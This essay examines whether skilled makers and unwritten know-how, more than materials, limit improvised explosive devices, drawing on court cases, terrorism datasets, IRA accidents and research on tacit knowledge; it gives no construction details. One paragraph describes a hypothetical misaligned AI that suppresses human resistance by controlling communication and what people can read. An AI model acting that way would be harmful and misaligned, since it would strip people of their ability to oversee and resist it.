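# Skilled bomb-makers and tacit knowledge as the limit on improvised weapons

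## What improvised explosive devices are and why skill might limit them

An improvised explosive device (IED) is a bomb with at least one part that someone has made or adapted outside its intended use. The definition sets no minimum or maximum level of sophistication, and the builder may work for a state, for an insurgent group or independently. It paraphrases one that Paul Gill, John Horgan and Jeffrey Lovelace distilled from nearly thirty earlier definitions. Benda and Doctor (2025) quote theirs at the start of *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States*, a study of 110 federal terrorism cases.

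Other definitions cover different sets of weapons. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, counted bombs that contain military or commercial parts and are used in a way the manufacturer did not intend. Its data cover terrorism by non-state actors from 1970 to 2004, so they exclude bombs used by states. But *How the IED Won* (Shell, 2017) points out that states improvise too, as the Assad government in Syria did when it dropped improvised barrel bombs from the air. King's College London's *Defining the device* reports that people who clear explosives after a war find it hard to write international standards for these devices without an agreed definition.

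Improvised explosive devices are much older than the acronym IED, and Shell traces them to Guy Fawkes in 1605. In the late nineteenth century, dynamite gave anarchists and nationalists in the United States a cheap, portable explosive. Benda and Doctor cite research that found more than 216 politically motivated bombings there between 1867 and 1934. They also cite a figure of 2,500 bombings in eighteen months in 1971 and 1972. These counts suggest that more than a handful of people can build a bomb, although they do not show how many of the devices worked as intended.

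### Who does what

A lone attacker does everything himself. An organised campaign usually divides the labour among five roles:

- The **financier** pays.
- The **supplier** obtains the materials.
- The **maker** builds the device.
- The **emplacer** puts it where it will go off.
- The **commander** picks targets and coordinates the rest.

American forces came to plan around these divisions. Todd Burnett, the senior enlisted adviser at the Pentagon's Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that his organisation had first focused on the device, then on training troops, and had then made the network its main target. He listed the people who finance, build and place bombs, and called the typical emplacer "very low-hanging fruit". A US military briefing from NDIA, a defence-industry association, lists makers, financiers and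 suppliers as the people to capture or kill.

Commanding attacks and building bombs can be separate roles, as two men whom Israel killed show. Byman's *Do Targeted Killings Work?* (2006) describes Salah Shehada, a Hamas commander who directed up to 52 operations in his last two years, and Yahya Ayyash, a bomb-maker whom both Palestinians and Israelis knew as "the Engineer" for his skill. Some groups build this division into their structure. According to *Terrorism and the IED*, from the London defence institute RUSI, most long-lived terrorist organisations try to keep the design of devices in a separate department. This lets people with an aptitude for the work concentrate on it and limits how many people know about a new design.

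The separation of roles matters because a group can lose people in one role and carry on in the others. Placing a device is dangerous but takes little learning, so an emplacer's death may set the group back a few days. The dispute is about whether a maker's death sets it back longer.

### Why the weapon matters to an occupier

Shell, a US Navy bomb-disposal officer who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, writes that IEDs caused 60 percent of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan, more than 3,500 in all. The share for Afghanistan is roughly right, but the share for Iraq and the total are too high. *Iraq Index* (O'Hanlon and Livingston, 2011) and the Congressional Research Service's *Trends in Active-Duty Military Deaths From 2006 Through 2021* (2022) give better-documented counts. The first is a Brookings Institution report that tabulates causes of death month by month, and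 the second uses Pentagon records.

| War and period | Count | US deaths, all causes | Deaths from IEDs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, March 2003 to October 2011 | O'Hanlon and Livingston | 4,480 | 1,895 (140 of them from car bombs) | 42% |
| Iraq, 2006 to 2021 | Congressional Research Service | 2,189 | about 1,050 | 48% |
| Afghanistan, 2006 to 2021 | Congressional Research Service | 2,016 | about 910 | 45% |

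Part of the gap comes from dividing by deaths from all causes, which include accidents, illness and suicide. Dividing instead by the 3,525 deaths that O'Hanlon and Livingston classify as hostile raises the Iraqi share to 54 percent, still below 60. The counts do not support the total of 3,500. Adding the longer Iraqi count to the Afghan one gives about 2,800. The Department of Defense's *Casualty Status* (2025) implies roughly 300 further American deaths in Afghanistan before 2006, and even if IEDs had caused all of them, the sum would reach only about 3,100.

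The 60 percent figure does fit some periods of the wars. In May 2007, IEDs killed 82 of the 126 Americans who died in Iraq. In Afghanistan, the IED share of all US casualties rose from 56 percent in 2009 to 63 percent in 2011, according to Common Dreams' *How the US Quietly Lost the IED War in Afghanistan* (2012). *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* (2010), from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the same raw casualty data can be presented in many different ways, and Shell's figures are an example. A safer summary for Iraq is that IEDs caused somewhat under half of all deaths and about half of deaths in combat.

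That is still more than any other weapon in the Iraqi table, and the bombs did harm beyond the deaths. Shell describes troops who had come to protect the population but instead sped past it in massive armoured vehicles, or drove through farmers' fields to stay off the roads. Commanders partitioned Baghdad with concrete walls twelve feet high. A device that cost $265 could disable a vehicle that cost $525,000. A patrol that found a bomb could at best end up no worse off than before, because the bomb's maker was somewhere else.

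American countermeasures helped in Iraq, where insurgents needed about five IED attacks to cause one casualty early in the war and about twenty later on. In Afghanistan, attacks became more effective through 2010, with the number needed per casualty falling from fourteen to eleven. Shell concludes that the US military did no better against the bombs than it did against the insurgencies. Since armour and detection had not solved the problem, the obvious next step was to consider the people behind the bombs.

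### The argument from skill

People have long claimed, usually in passing, that skilled people are the real limit on improvised weapons. The full argument has five premises.

1. Devices made by untrained people often fail.
2. What those people lack is tacit knowledge: know-how that comes from practice or from working beside others, and that written instructions do not convey.
3. Few people have this knowledge, and new makers are slow to train.
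4. States can remove makers faster than groups replace them.
5. Materials are easier to replace than makers.

The conclusion is that denying a resistance know-how and skilled people constrains it more than denying it materials.

Each premise can fail separately. If untrained people often fail because they lack decent materials, time or a place to practise, the first premise is true and the second is false. If a stranger could make a working device by following a text, every literate recruit would be a potential maker, and removing makers would not deprive a group of anything scarce. Unlike the first three premises, the fourth could be false even if skill limits what a group produces, because the makers may be too well hidden for any state to exploit that limit, or may live across a border. The conclusion is a comparison, so it also needs the fifth premise. Materials may be harder to come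 by than makers, even if makers are rare, slow to train and easy to catch.

Byman writes that the number of skilled terrorists is quite limited. He counts bomb makers, trainers, forgers, recruiters and leaders among them, and says they need many months, if not years, to become effective. He argues that a group that loses such people can still attract recruits, but the recruits do not pose the same threat. Because the claim covers all five roles, evidence for it may not apply to bomb makers in particular. Byman and Avi Dichter, a former head of Israel's domestic security service, have also said that there is "a bottom to the barrel", a phrase that Boston Review's *Assassinating Terrorists Does Not Work* quotes in order to dispute the idea.

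Whether a state can exhaust a group's supply of skilled makers depends on how fast the group gains them compared with how fast it loses them. A hypothetical group with twenty makers that trains one more each month would have none left after ten months if it lost three a month. If it lost one a month, it could go on indefinitely, even while the state reported steady successes. Byman illustrates this with two Israeli campaigns. In the 1980s, Israel killed Hezbollah leaders slowly enough that the group had time to train their successors fully. The later campaign against Hamas moved much faster, and Hamas struggled to find equally skilled substitutes.

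Critics attack this step first. Boston Review likens the practice to repeatedly beheading the hydra. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, observes that killing militant leaders degrades a group only if nobody can replace them. The objection is a good one about leaders, because a group can appoint new ones, sometimes within the day. It applies less easily to bomb-makers, who must learn a craft. However, some of the scarcity of makers may be deliberate. RUSI's account suggests that groups keep the circle of makers small for secrecy. If so, a group under pressure could teach more people and accept the risk of leaks, though that decision would not remove any scarcity caused by the difficulty of the craft.

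The question also comes up in some scenarios about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its makers and the public did not intend. In these scenarios, the AI disables human resistance without mass killing. It might control most communication, including what people can read, whom they can talk to and what their machines will tell them. If know-how is what limits improvised weapons, this control might also limit armed resistance, because know-how that text cannot carry is hard to spread in writing. Deleting text would not easily suppress it, though, since people pass it on in person.

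### Rival views

The oldest rival explanation is that materials are the limit. Even a skilled bomb-maker needs them, and a government can license, count and guard goods in ways it cannot guard knowledge. American doctrine partly reflected this view, since attacking the network included controlling material components. Shell's evidence counts against this view, because the devices got cheaper over both wars despite those controls. But Iraq was full of looted military munitions, and neither country's borders could be sealed. The falling prices therefore show that controls did not limit bomb-making in two badly policed countries, not that they could never do so in a well-policed one.

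A second camp considers popular support and safe territory more important than skill or materials. On this view, makers need neighbours who keep quiet and somewhere to work and teach, and a group that has these can rebuild whatever else it loses. Shell leans towards this view. He dates the turning point against IED casualties to 2008 in Iraq and 2013 in Afghanistan, and he credits the changed relationship between US troops and the local population more than any device. The shift in Iraq was large. O'Hanlon and Livingston record 83,575 people still enrolled in September 2009 in the Sons of Iraq, the programme for civilians who had sided with American forces against the insurgents. In the city of Kirkuk, the number of roadside bombs fell from 919 in 2007 to 142 in 2010. According to Common Dreams, American efforts in Afghanistan failed because they ignored the country's social and political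 realities.

In Iraq, more American troops arrived, Sunni tribesmen changed sides, and raids on bomb-building networks intensified, all within about eighteen months. Shell admits that the effects are difficult to separate. In Afghanistan, coalition casualties fell as Afghan forces took over the dangerous work, but IED attacks on those forces rose by 124 percent in 2012. Because attacks had shifted to Afghan forces, the drop in coalition casualties is little evidence of what limited the number of bombs.

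The last rival view is the most direct challenge because it accepts that skill once mattered but denies that it still does. Shell argues that technical knowledge is now everywhere and that the collapsing cost of technology has opened the field to "motivated amateurs". Benda and Doctor write that most IEDs take little formal training or knowledge to make. A defender of the argument from skill can answer that people pick up tacit knowledge without formal training, and Benda and Doctor themselves add that the maker's creativity and skill limit what a device can be. If technology has replaced skill, beginners' devices should now work most of the time, which researchers can check against the record of plots and attacks.

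## How often devices made by amateurs fail

The most direct evidence on beginners' bombs comes from American courts. Of the 110 federal cases that Benda and Doctor collected for 2009 to 2024, police and intelligence officers foiled roughly 88 (80 percent) before the attack began. Roughly 12 succeeded, and 10 failed for technical or operational reasons. A foiled plot does not show whether the bomb would have worked, so only the 22 or so launched attacks help show how often amateurs' bombs fail. About 45 percent of those attacks failed.

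Most of these people were probably amateurs. Benda and Doctor do not report who had training, but START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), which covers some of the same years, found few returned foreign fighters among the perpetrators. So amateurs' bombs fail slightly less than half the time, which is often enough to support the first premise. That rate is equally hard to reconcile with the view that technology has replaced skill and the view that untrained people can hardly make a bomb at all.

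### How far to trust the 45 percent

Twenty-two attacks is a small sample. Even if it were random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 27 to 65 percent. There may also have been fewer than 22 separate attacks. Benda and Doctor's table of defendants adds up to exactly 110, one for each case, so a plot with three defendants may have been counted as three cases.

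Some of the ten failures may also have had causes other than the device. The article's abstract attributes them to technical mistakes, but its results section refers to "a technical or operational failure", which could include an attacker with a working bomb who could not reach his target. If half of the ten failures were operational, the devices would have failed in five of the remaining 17 attacks, or 29 percent.

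Deciding which attacks count as launched is also difficult. In 2018 Cesar Sayoc mailed sixteen devices in a campaign against elected officials, and none exploded. Benda and Doctor describe the plot as thwarted by law enforcement, so they presumably count it as foiled, even though he had already mailed the devices. Moving this one case to the failures would raise the failure rate only from 45 to 48 percent, but counting devices instead of cases would add sixteen failures. Similarly, in 2011 a white supremacist left a bomb on the route of a parade in Spokane. Someone found it less than an hour before the start, and the authorities disarmed it. He had done everything he meant to do, but the outcome didn't show whether the bomb would have worked.

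The data also leave out anyone federal prosecutors never charged, including most attackers who died. The Boston bombing, one of the most harmful of the period, is included only because one of the two brothers survived. Leaving out the dead can bias the failure rate in either direction, because it omits successes, such as suicide bombers whose devices worked, as well as failures, such as people who blew themselves up at home. Bombers who were never identified are also missing, and they may be more capable than those who were caught. Benda and Doctor call their count a conservative estimate of the threat, which is fair for the number of plots but does not show whether the failure rate is too high or too low.

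The largest distortion probably comes from the 88 foiled cases. In 38 of the 110 cases, the plotters had acquired materials but had not got far enough to show how they meant to deliver a bomb. Others never had a real bomb, such as the man who tried to set off what he believed was a vehicle bomb at a Christmas tree lighting in Portland in 2010. If police mostly catch the clumsy, the people who get as far as launching an attack are more skilled than the average amateur, and the failure rate among everyone who would like to make a bomb is higher than 45 percent.

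### Plots that never reached a working bomb

START's data help show how this filtering happens. Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson studied 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017, involving weapons of every kind. A plot could fall into more than one category, such as partly successful and partly foiled. Outsiders wholly or partly foiled 82 percent of the plots. The researchers defined failure as either a mechanical mistake or a change of intention by the plotters. Sixteen plots failed at least partly, and six of those failed completely.

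Their figures allow a rough comparison with the bombing cases. Excluding every plot that was even partly foiled leaves 22, by coincidence the same number as before. Fifteen succeeded completely, six failed completely and one partly succeeded. That is a success rate of 68 percent for all weapons, against 55 percent for bombs in Benda and Doctor's cases. A lower rate for bombs is what one would expect if they are harder to use than guns, but the gap is only three attacks and could easily be due to chance.

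Almost half of the 121 foiled plots involved explosives, and almost a third were armed assaults. Bombings were more common among the foiled plots, and armed assaults among the successful ones. One likely reason is that a bomb takes longer to prepare, which gives the police more time. Another is that people who cannot make a bomb look for somebody who can. The authorities discovered 61 plots when the plotters were still only communicating their intentions. They stopped 21 of these while the plotters were trying to acquire the means. They let another 12 run to the final stage, and in most of those, undercover officers had supplied inert weapons.

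A shortage of skill can therefore appear in the statistics as successful policing. Neither dataset records whether a foiled plotter could have built a bomb unaided, so how much of the 80 percent this explains is unknown. The shortage also matters less where there are no undercover officers, because a beginner who asks for help, in an occupied country for example, might find a real bomb-maker.

People who acted alone succeeded surprisingly often. START classed about 14 percent of the plots as the work of true lone attackers, who had no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with fellow conspirators. Of the lone or possibly lone attackers, 63 percent had some success, compared with 21 percent of all 121 plots. Although they had nobody to teach them, they also had nobody to inform on them, and many may have used guns, so the figure is better evidence about detection than about skill at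 making bombs.

Police in Europe stop a smaller share. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), an article from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2 percent of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* calls this loss "plot attrition" and warns that standard research designs can give different results depending on whether they include foiled plots. However, information about foiled plots is often scarce or dubious. The chronology of European jihadism described in the University of Oslo's *foiled plots the untapped data resource* includes a foiled plot only if there is sound evidence of intent, a specified target (or a clear official statement that an attack was coming) and material steps towards carrying it out. These sources do not show whether an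 untested device would have gone off.

### Whether trained attackers do better

A 45 percent failure rate among amateurs is hard to interpret without the rate for trained attackers. If trained attackers fail just as often, the cause is probably something other than a lack of skill.

Most groups of plotters seem to have been willing to go ahead without training. In *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010*, Jordan (2012) classified 85 incidents, roughly two thirds of which involved explosives. In 29, at least one member of the group had spent time at a training camp or with an insurgency abroad. In the other 56, there was no evidence that anyone had.

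The best-known comparison of outcomes is between plots with and without veterans of foreign wars. Thomas Hegghammer found that plots involving such a veteran were more likely to go ahead and more likely to kill. Marc Sageman, using his own data, found that training abroad doubled a terrorist network's chance of success. Leduc (2016), in *Are returning foreign fighters dangerous?*, repeated Hegghammer's analysis on a larger version of the same dataset, with 175 plots instead of 106.

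| Plots in the West, 1990 to mid-2015 | Total | Executed | Share executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With at least one veteran foreign fighter | 76 | 18 | 24% |
| Without one | 99 | 24 | 24% |

The advantage had disappeared, and it did not return when Leduc adjusted for country and year. He describes the adjusted result as a small increase in the chance of execution, but the coefficient in his table is negative, which would mean a decrease. Either way, the effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

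His finding on casualties is less convincing. He found that veterans made attacks more harmful when he included the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but the effect disappeared when he left those three out as outliers. The averages he reports imply that the three attacks account for about nine tenths of the casualties in his data. Leaving them out makes sense for describing a typical plot but much less for judging what skill is worth, because rare and very destructive attacks are what one might expect skilled people to produce.

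A real advantage from training could also be hidden. *How dangerous are Domestic Terror Plotters with Foreign Fighter Experience?* used Hegghammer's data for the United States alone and found that a returned fighter made a plot less likely to go ahead and less likely to cause mass casualties. The article suggests that the police notice known fighters more easily. If training makes a bomb more reliable but its owner easier to catch, the two effects could cancel out and produce the identical percentages in Leduc's data.

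These studies test something close to the first premise, but not the premise itself. They count a plot as "executed" if it reached the attack stage, whether or not a device worked. A foreign fighter is also not necessarily a bomb-maker, since someone can spend a year at the front with a rifle and learn nothing about explosives. None of these datasets provides a proper test, which would include only launched bombings, record what the maker had learned and from whom, and compare how many of the devices worked.

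### Trained failures and self-taught successes

Individual attacks give more detail about who had trained, but they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. People remember them because they ended in disaster or farce, and the table below has the same selection bias.

| Attack | Training from a group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City, April 1995 | None known; the bomber was an army veteran | 168 people killed |
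| London, July 2005 | Two of the four bombers trained in Pakistan | 56 dead, including the bombers |
| London and Glasgow, June 2007 | None known | Two car bombs failed, then a burning jeep hit an airport terminal; no bystanders killed |
| Times Square, May 2010 | Some weeks in Pakistan | Car bomb failed |
| Stockholm, December 2010 | Trained in Iraq | Attack failed; only the bomber died |
| Oslo, July 2011 | None known | Bomb killed eight people |
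| Boston, April 2013 | None known | Three killed, more than 250 injured |
| New Orleans, January 2025 | None known; the attacker was an army veteran | Truck killed 14; the devices killed nobody |

Michael Kenney, who interviewed militants and police officers in Britain and Spain, compares two British attacks in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). The bombers of 2005, whom he describes as petty criminals, succeeded, while the attackers of 2007, who included medical doctors, failed. The later group's general education evidently didn't make up for something the earlier group had, which Kenney takes to be practical skill. But the groups differed in many ways besides training, and with only one attack by each, luck could explain the whole difference.

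Times Square and Stockholm are exceptions to this pattern. Faisal Shahzad had gone to Pakistan for instruction, and his car bomb still failed to explode. The Stockholm attacker, as Jordan recounts, had radicalised in Britain and travelled to Iraq, where an insurgent group trained him. Richard Reid also failed when he tried to blow up a transatlantic flight in December 2001. Jordan cites him as someone working under al-Qaeda's direction, in a discussion of cells that received instructions, training and sometimes explosives from a parent organisation. A few weeks in a camp are evidently not enough to make someone reliable, and an organisation's backing does not guarantee that its recruit will succeed.

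Defenders of the argument from skill believe that makers learn slowly, so they can plausibly reply that these men had too little training. But this reply becomes circular if success counts as proof of skill and failure as proof of inadequate training. To avoid this, one would have to judge the training before seeing the outcome.

The attacks in Oklahoma City, Oslo and Boston are much harder to explain away. Timothy McVeigh had been a gunner in the US Army, not a bomb specialist, and he killed more than three times as many people as the London bombers did. Anders Behring Breivik built the Oslo bomb alone. The Boston brothers killed three people and injured more than 250, according to Townhall's *ISIS-Inspired NYC Terrorists Formally Charged, Offer Startling Admission to Police* (2026). These attacks don't refute the first premise, which is that people without a group's training often fail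 to make deadly bombs, because some can still succeed catastrophically.

The three attacks still weaken the case for skill as a bottleneck. They show that some people can teach themselves, and a group that finds one such person may not need a teacher. The small number of such attacks does not show how rare the ability is, because very few Americans or Norwegians have wanted to carry one out. Under an occupation, far more people might want to try, and some of them would have the aptitude.

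McVeigh's and Breivik's circumstances might not apply so easily elsewhere. Both had months to prepare in peaceful countries, where shops were open and nobody was looking for them in particular. An equally able person living under curfews and searches would have less time and fewer places to work, which would make failure more likely.

The New Orleans attack of 1 January 2025, just after the period Benda and Doctor cover, also shows that a lack of skill with bombs can limit how many go off without limiting the violence nearly as much. The attacker had planned to use several improvised devices alongside his truck, and police found them afterwards in the vehicle and nearby. He killed fourteen people and injured dozens by driving into a crowd, and the devices caused none of the deaths.

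Cases from 2026 are just as mixed. In March, two men aged 18 and 19 allegedly threw two homemade bombs towards a protest near the New York mayor's home. Neither exploded, and police found a third device in a car the next day, according to The Hans India's *New York narrowly escaped ISIS-inspired attack when bomb failed to go off*. Lane's *Homegrown Jihad*, citing the criminal complaint, reports that one of the men had said they wanted to do something bigger than Boston. In July, an incendiary device exploded outside a federal building in Manhattan and injured two people, according to Israel National News' *Incendiary device explodes outside FBI building in Manhattan* (2026). The reports don't establish whether the suspect had any training. In Dublin, the authorities defused a bomb near the place where European leaders had dined during a summit. The Jerusalem Post's *Explosive device defused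 near Dublin venue where Emmanuel Macron, Burnham, Carney dined* called the bomb "crude but viable", so this was a foiled attack rather than a failed device.

These cases show no sign that beginners have become reliable, but there are too few cases to reveal a trend. Benda and Doctor's figures show cases rising to a peak of 16 in 2024, but not whether the share of devices that worked also rose.

### When bombs kill the people who handle them

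A bomb can also fail by going off too soon. This happened often enough in Northern Ireland that people in Belfast had a name for it, "own goals". According to The Independent's *IRA 'OWN GOALS'*, the IRA lost around 120 members to accidents during the conflict, and dozens of loyalists, the IRA's paramilitary opponents, were also killed by their own devices. The IRA figure includes accidental shootings, so fewer died in explosions.

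Some of the worst accidents happened early in the Troubles. In 1970 a bomb exploded while being made in a house in Londonderry, killing three IRA men and two other residents. In May 1972 an explosion in the Short Strand area of Belfast killed four IRA members and four civilians, according to a list headed *major killings*. Magill's *The Killing Fields, 1971* records that three months later a bomb exploded prematurely at a customs office in Newry, killing the three IRA members who were planting it and six civilians.

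These deaths fit the claim that inexperienced people make dangerous mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about bomb-makers, because people killed in an explosion may have been carrying a bomb that someone else built. The three IRA members at Newry were acting as emplacers at the time, whatever else they did for the organisation. To count only makers, a researcher would need to know each person's role. The online archive CAIN, for example, lists a 20-year-old IRA member who died in February 1976, a day after a bomb exploded prematurely. The entry gives the IRA as the organisation responsible for his death but does not say whether he had built the bomb.

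Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of bombs. The IRA and other groups set off thousands during the conflict, so even 120 deaths could mean a small risk per bomb. The Independent calls own goals a regular feature of the 1970s, which suggests that they became rarer later. The survivors may have learned, or they may have been using fewer bombs, and totals for the whole conflict are not enough to tell which.

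Own goals matter to the argument because a maker killed by his own bomb cannot try again, as he could after a bomb that failed to explode, unless the police traced him. If beginners are the most likely to die this way, then learning alone is dangerous, and some people who might have become skilled die before they do.

### One success among many attempts

Whether a failure rate of 45 percent is high depends on how many attempts there are and what the attackers need. If each device fails with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* devices works is 1 − *f*ⁿ. At a failure rate of 45 percent, the chance of at least one success is 55 percent with one attempt, 80 percent with two and 91 percent with three. Even if 90 percent of devices failed, 22 attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of producing at least one success. A high failure rate among amateurs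 therefore does little to prevent a single catastrophe if enough of them try.

This calculation overstates the attacker's chances when one person makes all the devices, because their failures are unlikely to be independent. A maker who has misunderstood something will probably repeat the mistake in every device. None of Sayoc's sixteen devices exploded, and neither did the two car bombs in London in 2007. Two weeks after the London bombings of July 2005, four more men took bombs onto the city's transport network, and all four bombs failed. The chance of success therefore depends more on the number of separate makers than on the number of bombs, and sixteen devices from one person may give an attacker little more chance than a single device.

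An insurgency has to keep producing bombs that work, and here too a moderate failure rate is less of an obstacle than it sounds. At a 45 percent failure rate, a group needs about 1.8 devices for each one that works. It can make up the difference by building more if materials are cheap and the people placing the devices usually get away. At 90 percent it needs ten, and each extra attempt gives its opponents another chance to catch someone or to recover a device and study it.

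A maker's risk of death or arrest can matter more than his failure rate. If each attack has a probability *c* of ending his career, and a fraction *f* of his bombs fail, he will average 1/*c* attacks and (1 − *f*)/*c* working bombs. A lone attacker whom the police always catch after his first attempt has *c* = 1, so he averages 0.55 working bombs at the American failure rate. Cutting that rate to 10 percent would raise his average only to 0.9. An equally skilled maker who stays behind while others place his devices, and who has a 5 percent chance of being killed or arrested after each attack, would average eleven working bombs.

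## What written instructions leave out

Amateurs' bombs fail slightly less than half the time, but that rate does not show what their makers lacked. According to the second premise of the argument from skill, they lacked tacit knowledge, a term that comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi pointed out that he could ride a bicycle without being able to say how he kept his balance, even if his idea of how he did it was completely wrong. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) adds that people can pick out a familiar face from a million others without being able to explain how.

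In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis recounts Polanyi's political reasons for caring about tacit knowledge. Polanyi believed that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had attacked scientific freedom, and he feared that Britain would start planning research too. He reasoned that if scientists' most important knowledge was too personal for a state to possess, the state could not run science and should leave it alone. Whether bomb-makers' knowledge is as hard to take over or pass on depends on why nobody has written it down.

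### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. Those who succeeded had all been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working one. Collins described the process as more like learning a language than collecting information.

Decades later, Collins concluded in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of what the laser builders had needed was tacit "for no deep reason". Sometimes people were keeping secrets, and sometimes an expert did not realise what a newcomer needed to know. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and his *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* explains that people could describe it if they made the effort. He separates it from somatic tacit knowledge, which is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle, and from collective tacit knowledge,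 which belongs to a community and which people acquire by taking part in its life. His example of collective tacit knowledge is a master baker. Machines can do much of a baker's work, but judging whether a loaf is good enough depends on standards that bakers and their customers share.

These kinds usually occur together, and a learner cannot easily tell them apart, because spending time with an expert helps with all of them. But the differences matter a great deal to anyone who wants to keep a skill rare. If beginners mostly lack relational knowledge, a better manual would help them, and so would a person or AI system that could answer their questions. If they lack somatic knowledge, they have to practise, no matter what they read. Collins thinks experts could in principle spell out somatic knowledge too, but a full account of how cyclists balance would still not teach anyone to ride.

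The second premise therefore needs more support than the fact that bomb-makers usually learn from one another in person. The laser builders also learned that way, though much of what they learned could have been written down.

### Learning from manuals and learning by doing

*Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) uses two Greek words to distinguish kinds of knowledge. *Techne* is technical knowledge, the same everywhere, that an expert can break into small, logical steps and put in a manual or teach at a camp. *Mētis* is practical knowledge that people build up gradually by doing something, and it varies from place to place. Kenney argues that online material spreads techne well and mētis badly, and suggests that this is one reason al-Qaeda had not made better use of the Internet for training.

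His evidence comes from five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, described in his National Institute of Justice article. He interviewed many militants, including former Guantánamo detainees and members of the Islamist group al-Muhajiroun, and dozens of officers and analysts from agencies such as the FBI, London's Metropolitan Police and the Spanish Civil Guard. He also read court documents from both countries.

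Kenney found that militants need practice to become competent, but practising exposes them to surveillance. Groups that cut practice short to stay hidden send out people who have barely done what they were taught, and who make mistakes that observant police officers can notice. Suicide attacks make this inexperience worse, because what the attacker learned is lost when he dies.

Tacit knowledge is a much tighter limit in a well-policed city than in an insurgent stronghold, because it takes practice to acquire and practice risks arrest. Suppose a beginner needs twenty practice sessions, and each carries a 5 percent risk of arrest. His chance of completing all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If the risk is 1 percent, his chance rises to 82 percent. Where the state has lost control of territory, the risk may be close to zero, and the main constraint is time. This difference fits the rival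 view that safe territory matters most.

Kenney's examples also show that he means much more by mētis than skill with bombs. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia before al-Qaeda chose them as pilots for the September 11 attacks. They struggled to rent an apartment in southern California, let alone learn English and complete pilot training. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years. This is good evidence that foreign fighters lack the local knowledge they need in the West, but weak evidence about who can make a working device, since the hijackers did not need one. Insurgents fighting in their home town already speak the language and know the streets, so a popular resistance would have plenty of the kind of mētis these men lacked most.

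### What interviews and court records can establish

Kenney's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) uses interviews with current or former militants and with officials for its case studies of Spain and the United Kingdom. Such interviews, together with court records, can establish who trained where, whom they knew and the order of events. They also show what militants and police officers believe matters most.

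Court records and interviews with militants and police are weak evidence of why a device failed. A prosecutor has to prove what the defendants intended and did, and can win the case without showing that more practice would have made the bomb work. Militants who agree to talk may exaggerate or hide what they know, and many have probably never built anything. Police officers mostly see the people they caught. Someone with a truly tacit skill also cannot fully describe it in an interview. He can report that practice mattered to him, but his account is a poor measure of how much.

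A deadly attack does not prove that the attackers were skilled. In *How Terrorists Learn*, a 2009 National Institute of Justice interview, Kenney disputes the image of the "superterrorist" who plans and executes attacks with great sophistication. Militants in Britain and Spain made basic mistakes, such as getting traffic tickets and acting suspiciously when police questioned them, yet some of their attacks were among the deadliest in Europe.

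### Other things a failed attacker may lack

An attempt can fail for several reasons that look alike from outside. The table lists the evidence that would distinguish a lack of tacit knowledge from three of the others.

| What the attacker lacked | What would have helped | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practice, or time with an experienced maker | He failed with correct instructions and sound materials, and did better after practising |
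| A fact that others kept secret | Someone telling him | He succeeded as soon as he learned the fact |
| Nerve | Resolve, or pressure from others | The device was sound, but he did not use it |
| Local contacts | An introduction | He knew what to do but never got what he needed |

Collins counts secrets as relational tacit knowledge, which makes sense for his purposes because a newcomer cannot tell whether an expert is hiding something or has forgotten to mention it. The argument from skill has to distinguish secrets from skill, because one leak can give a secret to everyone, whereas each new maker has to practise to gain the skill. Some of what looks like skill in organised groups may be the deliberate secrecy that RUSI describes.

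Researchers can easily mistake a lack of nerve for a lack of skill when they count the two together, as START did when it classed a change of intention as a failure. Contacts are harder to separate from skill, as the Madrid train bombings of 2004 show. One of the plotters, Jamal Ahmidan, was an experienced hashish smuggler. A drug dealer named Rafa Zouhier connected him to José Emilio Suárez Trashorras, a former miner with access to explosives. Without that introduction the plot might have stalled, even though the plotters' skills would have been the same.

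Kenney treats these criminal connections as a source of mētis. In the argument that skill limits improvised weapons, they belong with materials, because they gave Ahmidan access to explosives. If researchers count such access as skill, they will find skill scarcer than materials only because of how they defined the terms.

### Whether the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons

The most developed argument for the importance of unwritten knowledge concerns nuclear weapons, which are far more complicated than improvised ones. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue, in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), that the world could partly "uninvent" them. They reason that written knowledge survives as long as people store copies of it, but skills decay without practice and can die out if no new generation learns them from the old one. Modern archaeologists, for example,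 believe they have recovered the lost craft of making flint tools, but nobody can be sure that they work the way their ancestors did. If designing nuclear weapons depends on such skills, a pause of perhaps two generations would force future designers to reinvent much of the work, even if they had the old documents.

MacKenzie and Spinardi offer three kinds of evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The first is the wartime history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. By their account, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to go there because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

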